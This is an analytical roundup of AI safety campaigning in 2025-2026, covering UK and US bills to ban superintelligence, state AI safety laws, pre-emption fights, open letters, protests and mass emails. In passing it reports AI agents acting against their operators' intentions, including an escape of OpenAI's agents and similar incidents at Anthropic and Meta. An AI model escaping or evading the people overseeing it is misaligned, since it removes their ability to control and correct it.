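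Sobel went further on 8 September 2026, when he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI wrote the bill, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The group had been using its website to invite MPs to introduce a bill it had written. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit developing, deploying or operating such systems in the UK.

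The bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace, evade or subvert the people who are supposed to be in charge. The ban would come too late if nobody judged that ability until the system existed, so the bill also provides for monitoring and restricting the steps that lead to superintelligence. It would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

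In his speech Sobel compared a superintelligent system to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", under no one's command. The timing helped him, because a day earlier Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had told MPs about a series of incidents over the summer in which AI agents did things their operators had not intended. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute had all reported such cases. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covered Sobel's bill together with the American one that Sanders had announced five days before.

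The government turned the bill down the same day. It said a ban wasn't the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). ControlAI published the letter.

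The letter shows that a large group in Parliament was prepared to explicitly back a ban. It is better evidence of that support than the campaign statement, because its signatories endorsed a specific bill that the government had just rejected. More than 70 people signed the letter, compared with the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. Some of the 70 may not have signed the statement, so the figures don't show how many of the 93 were willing to go further.

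### Why the bill had little chance

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. If the House lets the bill proceed, the MP names a day for its second reading, the first debate on its principles. The bill then joins a queue of private members' bills, which MPs debate on certain Fridays. According to Hansard Society guidance, only the first bill in the queue is certain of a debate. MPs debate the next one only if the previous debate ends by 2.30pm. After that time, a bill can advance only if nobody objects.

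Government bills have a protected timetable, but private members' bills don't. A government that dislikes one rarely has to defeat it in a vote, since a single objection late on a Friday is enough to block it. The Hansard Society's *Guide to Private Members' Bills* (2022) says that few Ten Minute Rule bills become law and that their main use is to start a debate and test opinion. Some MPs never have the text printed, because the speech has already given them the publicity they wanted.

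MPs are very unlikely to have debated Sobel's bill on its scheduled date, 13 November. It was 12th of 28 bills in the advance list from UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026), so MPs would have had to finish 11 other debates between 9.30am and 2.30pm to reach it. After 2.30pm, one objection would have stopped it, and the government had already said that it opposed the bill.

Sobel's bill may not have stayed on the list. Under a Commons rule published by UK Parliament (2022), a bill loses its second reading date if it has not been printed by the time the House rises on the previous sitting day. The bill is not among the 28 private members' bills that UK Parliament listed for 4 December, although 15 of those listed for 13 November appear there again. Its date may have lapsed, or Sobel may have chosen a later one.

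In December 2025, MPs debated AI safety without a bill before them in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). In November 2026, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who supports the campaign, was preparing to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI (Davies, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, 2026).

The government's position also began to change that month. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on gaps in Britain's AI safeguards. One gap it listed was the lack of a power to stop dangerous systems. NC12 would have supplied a similar power. On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that countries must agree that humans should always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in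 the sand* (2026).

ControlAI has argued for something like this since 2024, but others have a better claim to have prompted the change. Burnham quoted a letter, received the day before, in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that his committee's report had set out many of the principles Burnham adopted. Only one of the committee's 11 members, Chris Bloore, appears on ControlAI's list of supporters. ControlAI has mostly briefed backbenchers and peers, while AI companies concentrate on ministers, who decide what the government will support.

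### Canada and Germany

ControlAI has taken the same method abroad, with one employee each in Canada and Germany, in addition to its separate work in the United States. In March 2026 the group's founder, Andrea Miotti, reported that the two employees had briefed more than 100 lawmakers, up from about 50 two months earlier (Andrea, 2026). By May the employee in Canada alone had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, according to lgonza and a co-author.

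According to ControlAI, these meetings led to a series of parliamentary hearings in Canada on AI risk and superintelligence. Miotti and a colleague testified, as did Tegmark and Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that also wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The campaigners got a formal audience much sooner in Canada than in Britain. The hearings are limited evidence of what Canadian politicians think, because many of the named witnesses already shared ControlAI's view.

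About 30 Canadian lawmakers now support the campaign. That is about 30% of the 100 the employee had briefed as of May, and a smaller share if there have been more briefings since. In Britain the rate is nearly half. For Germany, ControlAI has published the number of briefings but no comparable number of supporters, and it has reported no hearings.

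## Lobbying Congress and the American states

An American legislator can do far more with a campaigner's draft bill than a British backbencher, because no cabinet controls the timetable of Congress or the state legislatures. Some states, including Nebraska, also hold a public hearing on every bill. Non-profits in the United States therefore concentrate on particular bills, and they have had most of their success in the states.

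### From draft to law

A campaign first needs a legislator to introduce its bill, preferably one from the majority party. Andrew Doris, an analyst at the Secure AI Project, registered as a lobbyist in Utah in October 2025. Three months later State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety plans. Encode had given $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign shortly before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*. The timing invites suspicion, but Fiefia may have agreed to introduce the bill before the donation, since campaigners had been working in Utah for months.

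Campaigns usually offer legislators draft text, often adapted from another state's law. They may also hire a lobbyist who knows the members, since groups from Washington or San Francisco seldom do. In Utah, the Secure AI Project hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican Speaker of the state's House. The two groups also commissioned a poll, and the Secure AI Project said that 91% of both Republicans and Democrats supported the bill. Such figures help a legislator reassure colleagues, but they are weak evidence of settled opinion because few voters can have heard of a bill only days old.

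At the hearing, the campaign's own expert explains the bill, but other witnesses often matter more. A parent, a church or the state's attorney general can show legislators that people outside the AI safety movement care about the bill. Coalition letters serve the same purpose. The bill's author then gives up some provisions to win votes or the governor's signature, and the non-profits have to decide whether the amended bill is still worth supporting.

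### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action. The bill would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage, and to have a way to shut a model down completely.

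OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Their most serious objection was to liability, because a developer can't foresee everything that other people will do with a model, especially one that anybody can download and alter. Opponents also argued that Congress, not California, should deal with national security risks.

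Wiener made large concessions in August 2024, many of them at Anthropic's request. He dropped a proposed state agency for advanced AI and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and he limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The other large opponents still opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

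In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. That can't fully explain the veto, because exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. The two bills differed more in what they required developers to do.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
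| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
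| Maximum penalty | A share of the model's computing cost, starting at 10% | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 and SB 53 both protected employees who report dangers and proposed a public computing cluster for researchers. But under SB 53, a company largely sets its own safety standard, and the state can penalise it for failing to follow that standard. The largest developers had already promised to publish such standards, so the law burdened them much less than SB 1047 would have.

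After the veto, Newsom also sought advice from a group of experts co-led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In its June 2025 report, the group favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match. Anthropic endorsed the new bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European rules instead. It had by then subpoenaed Encode in its lawsuit with Elon Musk.

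The sponsors deserve substantial credit for SB 53. They kept pushing for a bill after Newsom vetoed the first one, and that veto led directly to the expert group whose report helped the second. But Newsom decided how far the law would go, and he approved it only without the duties that the industry had opposed most strongly.

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes got New York's RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025. The bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after the sponsors agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The campaigners kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's.

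### The moratorium of 2025

State laws do little for the campaigns if Congress overrides them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) helped organise a protest letter from 260 state legislators, including at least one from every state. State Representative Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and State Senator Larson, a South Dakota Democrat, led the letter, according to Encode's *New open letter raises the pressure on OpenAI to answer key questions*. On 28 June, Encode and three children's and youth groups released a letter from more than 140 organisations asking the Senate to drop the moratorium (Encode, 2025).

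Seventeen Republican governors objected as well. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly accepted a compromise that would have protected state laws on children's online safety, then abandoned it and led the amendment to remove the moratorium, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska’s Pillen among 17 Republican governors to oppose congressional AI moratorium*. On 1 July the Senate passed her amendment 99 to 1.

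Opposition to pre-emption was weaker than the vote suggests. The moratorium was lost once Blackburn's deal had collapsed, and even Senator Ted Cruz, its main advocate, voted to remove it. The non-profits helped to assemble the opposition and made it visibly bipartisan. The governors and Blackburn probably mattered more, because Republicans controlled the Senate and could have passed the moratorium without any Democratic votes. The coalition's letter came only three days before the vote, after the governors had declared their opposition.

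By November Republican leaders were circulating pre-emption language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. When that attempt failed too, President Trump signed an executive order instead on 11 December.

The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. States whose laws the administration considered "onerous" would lose some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), answered that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Butler is right that an order can't repeal a statute, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost money can still lead a state to reconsider its law. Colorado replaced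 its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

### Nebraska in 2026

The White House also began to lobby Republican states directly. Encode and the Secure AI Project were already working in several of them, and in early January 2026 both hired the same Nebraska firm, Radcliffe, Gilbertson & Brady. The two groups spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there between January and mid-March, on top of staff time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026).

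Senator Tanya Storer, a Republican, introduced their bill, LB 1083, on 15 January. It borrowed heavily from California, including the 10²⁶ threshold, the 15-day and 24-hour reporting deadlines and the $1 million penalty, and added safety plans for large chatbot services used by children. At the hearing on 9 February, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*, Doris argued that legislators lack the expertise to write technical rules, so developers should write their own and the state should hold them to their promises. The attorney general's office, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and the Nebraska Family Alliance also supported the bill, and nobody testified against it.

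Opposition came later, on 18 March, when CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wrote to Storer that the bill had vague definitions, would add to a patchwork of state laws and would encourage frivolous lawsuits by letting employees sue. It preferred a rival bill, LB 1185, which required chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and added protections for children. Google had supported LB 1185 at its hearing, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Legislative committee hears proposals to regulate AI chatbots*.

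Six days after CCIA's letter, the committee filed an amendment that replaced the whole text of LB 1083, including its requirements for developers of the most powerful models, with a different bill about human-like chatbots. Seven senators voted to advance the amended bill and none voted against, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026). The bill died on 17 April, as LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) records. Three days earlier, the governor had signed LB 525, a farm data bill to which legislators had added parts of LB 1185.

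Judging from the new text, the White House had more to do with the change than CCIA. The text let users and parents sue chatbot companies for up to $10,000 per incident or their actual losses, whichever was greater, and CCIA had just complained about a much narrower right to sue. But regulating chatbots to protect children fit the exceptions the administration allowed. White House officials had pressed legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to change their bills, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026). Senator Ken Yager, who wrote the Tennessee bill, said openly that after a phone call that morning he had amended it at the White House's suggestion, so that it covered "only chatbots".

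The Washington Examiner complained that groups with left-wing staff and donors were driving a wedge between the president and Republican states. It also objected that they presented a national effort as a local one, citing Tennesseans for AI Safety, a campaign the two groups ran in Tennessee. Encode replied that it is non-partisan and works with policymakers in both parties. The Secure AI Project said the public overwhelmingly supports safeguards in every state where it works, and that this probably explains much of the interest it gets from elected officials.

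Those replies answer the charge of partisanship better than the complaint about the name. A Tennessee voter could easily assume that local residents had founded Tennesseans for AI Safety. That complaint is weaker in Nebraska, where Doris testified under his employer's name and several other supporters were well-known Nebraska institutions.

Nebraska also shows how much the campaigns depend on who governs a state. Similar bills became law in California, New York and Illinois, where Democrats hold the governor's office and both chambers and a call from Trump's staff has little influence. ARI nevertheless announced new staff in September 2026 for a state-level arm covering all 50 states, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026).

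### Pre-emption at the end of 2026

Before Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat in Congress, came out in support of pre-emption, ARI, Encode, Public Citizen and others backed a petition urging her not to cosponsor a ban on state AI laws. More than 3,800 Massachusetts voters signed it. On 4 June she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, nevertheless released a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

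Some industry groups opposed the draft, along with civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Public Citizen, a consumer group, however, said that the technology companies were celebrating.

Trahan and Obernolte spent seven weeks taking comments and then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new federal official. It would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in those three areas. The bill's narrower scope helped to win over Public Knowledge, another consumer group, according to Capitol Releases, which republishes congressional press statements. One supporter still wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements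 were ready. That concern was reasonable, because the three areas are the main subjects of the laws that campaigners had won in California, New York and Illinois.

On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed "floor" pre-emption, under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal law. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, for instance, if the federal deadline were longer. Companies would probably still ask the courts to decide which of two quite different laws is more protective.

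The petition failed in its immediate aim, but the pressure on Trahan probably contributed to her later retreat. Her office attributed the July changes to comments from interested groups. Other things had also changed by November. The Hugging Face attack had made federal safety rules more urgent, and the elections had given Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. A Democratic majority has less reason to accept a bill that weakens Democratic states' laws.

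As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. The executive order remains in force, although Democratic senators have introduced a bill to repeal it. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement arguing that existing federal law already displaces some state rules, and EPIC disputes the agency's authority to do so.

The safety groups are open to some national standards. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, lists ARI, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI among the supporters of her federal bill. Blackburn says the bill would achieve the goals of Trump's legislative framework of March 2026, which EPIC had condemned as "light on protection". The groups' support for a national standard depends largely on what Congress offers in exchange for the state laws.

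### ControlAI and the bill to ban superintelligence

ControlAI has done less in Washington than in London. According to lgonza and a co-author, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, in about nine months. Congress has 535 voting members, so ControlAI reached about 3% of them in person and at least a sixth of their offices. It briefed roughly 100 offices per staff-year, compared with about 40 meetings per staff-year in Britain, but most of the American briefings were with aides, who are easier to see. Aides do much of the work on bills, so the meetings may still have been useful. Lgonza and the co-author report no count of American supporters to compare with the 93 at Westminster.

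ControlAI can't take much credit for the interest of Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act that the group supports. Lieu had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI before the group's parliamentary campaign began, and was then the only sitting legislator in the world to have done so.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September 2026, nearly three weeks after announcing it. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios. The bill would ban systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", in the words of the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The second definition is broad enough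 that an opponent could argue it already covers models on sale.

The bill's pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). The technology think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban "a profound mistake" that would delay medical and scientific advances and keep costs high for families.

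Food & Water Watch, an environmental organisation with no background in AI safety, publicly backed the bill. Its petition, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, asks people to tell their members of Congress to pass it. Sanders's announcement of 3 September named no supporting organisations. He and Casar justified the ban by pointing to the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and the companies' earlier promises to stop if their systems became unsafe. ControlAI had been asking for such a ban for much longer and may have made the idea more familiar in Congress, but the incidents better explain the bill's timing.

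## Open letters, protests and mass messages

Anyone who agrees with Food & Water Watch's petition can sign it, whereas the organisers of an open letter first seek signatories whom journalists and ministers will recognise, then invite everyone else. Apart from a website, an open letter mainly takes staff time to find signatories and check that their signatures are real. The March 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training carried, in its first days, the name of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had not signed it.

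### Three open letters

The pause letter ran to several hundred words, and its reasons for a six-month halt included propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control. This detail gave people plenty to disagree with. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for two decades, wanted an indefinite pause.

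David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, suggested publishing a single sentence, and the Center for AI Safety did so in May 2023. The sentence calls for attention to the risk of extinction without specifying any action, so the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it and carry on building larger models. None of the three signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

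| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Several hundred words | 22 words | 30 words |
| Request | Six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No specific action | Ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly approves |
| Signatories | More than 30,000, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | Hundreds, including over 100 professors of AI | More than 100,000, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon |
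| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None signed | All signed | None signed |

No company paused in 2023, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. On the pause letter's first anniversary, the Future of Life Institute noted that companies had invested heavily in infrastructure for training even larger systems. The letter's main effect was probably to get the idea of a pause onto the political agenda. PauseAI took up the demand within two months of the letter.

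The May statement had more effect on governments. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, shared it online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". About a week later he announced an international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November. The summit can't be credited to the statement alone, because Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies a few days before the statement appeared. The statement has also helped later campaigns. ControlAI's campaign statement opens by paraphrasing it, and two of its signatories, Ted Lieu and Lord Fairfax, later raised the subject in their own legislatures.

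Less than a year after the October 2025 statement, legislators in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence. It is hard to tell how much the statement contributed, because ControlAI wrote the British bill and the Hugging Face attack came in between. The statement did show that people who agree on little else could support a ban. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) extended that coalition from individuals to organisations. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, ControlAI and PauseAI. A union's endorsement may be more useful than a celebrity's if the union asks its members to write to Congress.

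### Marches and local groups

PauseAI's first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in May 2023, drew a handful of people. A year later its supporters demonstrated in 13 countries before an AI summit in Seoul. In February 2026 about 300 people marched in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. The protests have grown, but they are still much smaller than the marches against nuclear weapons in the 1980s, which drew hundreds of thousands.

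PauseAI organised the London march with groups that campaign on AI's present harms, so some of the 300 may not have come to demand a pause. Da Rui and Fournes write that these marchers came to support a pause "of their own accord" at an assembly afterwards, but this is PauseAI's account of its own event. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on their post, estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI.

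Da Rui and Fournes regard a march as a signal to politicians. They draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that politicians take notice of a movement when its members seem worthy, united, numerous and committed. PauseAI is weakest on numbers, though press coverage partly makes up for this. The BBC and *MIT Technology Review* reported on the London march, and newspapers have used pictures of its placards to illustrate stories about public worry over AI.

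PauseAI's clearest result came from a letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, written by its British chapter and signed by 60 policymakers. *Time*'s article about the letter established that the company had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later the company gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. It may have planned to do so anyway, but doing so met a specific and feasible request in the letter.

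PauseAI spends much of its money and effort on training organisers. PauseAI UK ran a conference in London in June 2025 for about 60 volunteers, and a second one in Brussels trained about 80 people from 15 countries. Within weeks, some of the Brussels group had founded a Belgian chapter. The French chapter has more than 100 paying members and its own payroll. Da Rui and Fournes justify this approach with the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have organised before.

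In June 2026 PauseAI had enough money to last until October. It said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million for its expansion plan. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that such groups are badly underfunded and could put more money to use within weeks. Most groups in this roundup wrote their own entries, and nobody independently verified their claims. Gates also founded one of the groups, Humans in Control, and so isn't a neutral judge of their funding needs.

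Humans in Control (2026) started in January and is now led by Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org. Its paid staff train volunteers, who then recruit and lead their own teams. It hopes to make AI an issue in the 2028 presidential primaries, when volunteers can question candidates who haven't yet settled their positions. The group acknowledges that local organising may grow too slowly for 2028, and that people who care about jobs or child safety may not want to campaign about losing control of AI. It planned a day of public presentations across the United States for 14 November, but it measures success by whether volunteers stay and run teams without close supervision, and it says it is too early to judge that.

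### Hunger strikes and blockades

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, the co-founder of Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing more powerful models if its competitors agreed to stop too. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week on medical advice, while Reichstadter went on for about a month. The strikers won press attention for very little money, at some risk to their health, but neither company changed its plans. Anthropic released its next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 29 September.

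Stop AI's blockades have led to arrests and a criminal trial, which the group has used to keep making its case. In November 2025 the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which was defending some of its members, served a subpoena on Altman while he was on stage at a public event, attracting more notice than most leaflets could have. The consequences for members have since become more serious, with Wynd Kaufmyn sentenced to jail in August 2026.

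Later that November, Stop AI announced that a senior member had allegedly made statements "renouncing nonviolence" and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. The member, co-founder Sam Kirchner, had disappeared. Stop AI feared that he might attack OpenAI's staff, so it warned the police and the company, which locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

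Stop AI acted responsibly in raising the alarm, but many people will have first heard of the group through the lockdown. PauseAI had reason to worry, since Stop AI grew out of it and their names are easy to confuse. Da Rui and Fournes say that being associated with violence could be "catastrophic" for their movement, and that PauseAI will publicly break with anyone who advocates violence.

### What studies of protest have found

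Large, peaceful protests can change votes. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and colleagues, 2013) studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the country on 15 April 2009. It compared places where it rained that day with similar places that stayed dry. Rain keeps people at home but has no other obvious connection with politics, so later differences between the two groups were probably due to rally size. In the dry places, the movement grew stronger and Republicans did better in the 2010 elections, gaining more than one extra vote for each extra protester.

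The Tea Party rallies seem to have worked partly by starting organisations that outlived them, which is encouraging for PauseAI's emphasis on local groups. But the Tea Party brought out hundreds of thousands of people in one day and had a major party to support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, was an early Tea Party organiser, yet his new group has relied more on advertising than on rallies.

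Disruptive protest usually makes the protesters less popular. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people read about or watched protests of varying severity. Actions such as blocking roads or damaging property reduced support for the movement because observers found it harder to identify with the protesters. The dilemma is that the same actions attract the most publicity.

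A more moderate group may still benefit, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants who read about both a moderate and a radical faction supported the moderates more than those who read only about the moderates. The effect came from radical tactics such as property damage, which made the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, and not from radical demands.

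Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a week in November 2022 when activists from Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have increased their support for Friends of the Earth. The rise is small, and the study had no comparison group that the protests couldn't reach. A United Nations climate conference also opened that week and may itself have raised support for environmental groups.

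The AI campaigns can't count on the same benefit. Nearly everyone in Britain had heard of Friends of the Earth, so they could contrast it with the motorway protesters. Far fewer have heard of PauseAI, and someone who learns about it and Stop AI from one story about a threatened attack may not distinguish them. The effect is more plausible among legislators and their staff, who are more likely to know the groups apart. A ControlAI adviser with a three-paragraph statement probably looks moderate to anyone who has just read about Stop AI.

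### Messages to legislators

Online tools let supporters join an email campaign with little effort. On ControlAI's *Write to your MP* page, a visitor types in a postcode, and the tool writes an email and sends it to the right MP. PauseAI has a similar tool, Activoice, which takes less than a minute to use. PauseAI's first campaign across its whole federation, timed for an AI summit in India, produced thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries.

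ControlAI's totals are much larger. Andrea Miotti reports that more than 30,000 people had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British legislators by January 2026. That is about five messages each, which doesn't take much commitment, since an American who wrote twice to both senators and their representative would send six.

Only a small part of this reached Westminster. ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain, and the British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Spread evenly over 650 MPs, that is about 15 emails each in more than a year. If those emails won the estimated five to ten signatures, each signature took:

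- 10,000 ÷ 10 = 1,000 emails, at best
- 10,000 ÷ 5 = 2,000 emails, at worst

The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate it relies on is weak. Lgonza gives no method for deciding which politicians signed because of the emails. Some may have signed anyway, since the staff were contacting them at the same time. An error of three or four politicians would also change the result greatly. For example, if the emails won two signatures, each signature took 5,000 emails.

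The estimate could just as easily be too low. An MP who has had 20 emails about superintelligence may agree to a briefing and sign there, and ControlAI would then credit the briefing rather than the emails. García Martínez says that more and more constituents were writing to their MPs while introductions from existing supporters were making meetings easier to get, but she doesn't separate the two effects.

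Mass emails may be worthwhile even if it takes 2,000 of them to win one signature. At a minute each, they take volunteers about 33 hours. ControlAI's three parliamentary staff worked for 16 months to reach 125 supporters, or about eight working days (60 hours) each. This comparison makes the emails look more efficient than they are, because it leaves out the work of building a list of 50,000 British subscribers. But volunteers send the emails while paid staff give the briefings, so a campaign has good reason to do both.

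People on a group's mailing list write more letters when the group asks them to. In 2019, Britain's main anti-Brexit organisation randomly assigned 119,362 supporters whose MPs disagreed with it to receive one of four emails or none. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, found that 3.4% of those who got an email then wrote to their MP, compared with 0.1% of those who didn't. Stressing urgency or pointing out that the MP disagreed made no difference on average, but the most engaged supporters were more likely to write when told that their MP disagreed.

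If ControlAI's British subscribers responded at the same rate, one appeal to all 50,000 would produce about 1,700 emails and, on the estimate above, roughly one new supporter. The real rate may well be lower, because superintelligence does not dominate British politics now as Brexit did in 2019.

Legislators sometimes respond to messages from constituents. For *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. Those who got calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. The effect was large, but the callers were asking for a vote on one uncontroversial bill, and a phone call takes more effort than clicking a button to send a message.

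Campaigners disagree about how much the effort behind a message matters. People planning a similar email tool for a foreign aid campaign learned in meetings that MPs and their staff tend to dismiss identical letters, assuming that the senders didn't really write them. Da Rui and Fournes reply that representatives judge letters by their number and the commitment behind them, and rely on expert briefers for the arguments. A tool that takes less than a minute to use can increase the number of letters but does little to show commitment. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) tells readers to write, call and visit in person, because representatives take personal contact that takes effort very seriously. The Michigan result fits that advice, though the study did not compare calls with automated emails.

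### Advertising and online creators

Advertising reaches people who would never join a mailing list. The Alliance for Secure AI started in 2025 with an advertising campaign that cost at least $100,000 and warned about advanced AI in different terms for different political audiences. PauseAI has never run a paid campaign of that kind. According to its undated list of achievements, it receives $10,000 a month in free search advertising from Google. Google gives such grants to many non-profits, and this one helps PauseAI recruit people who protest outside Google's offices.

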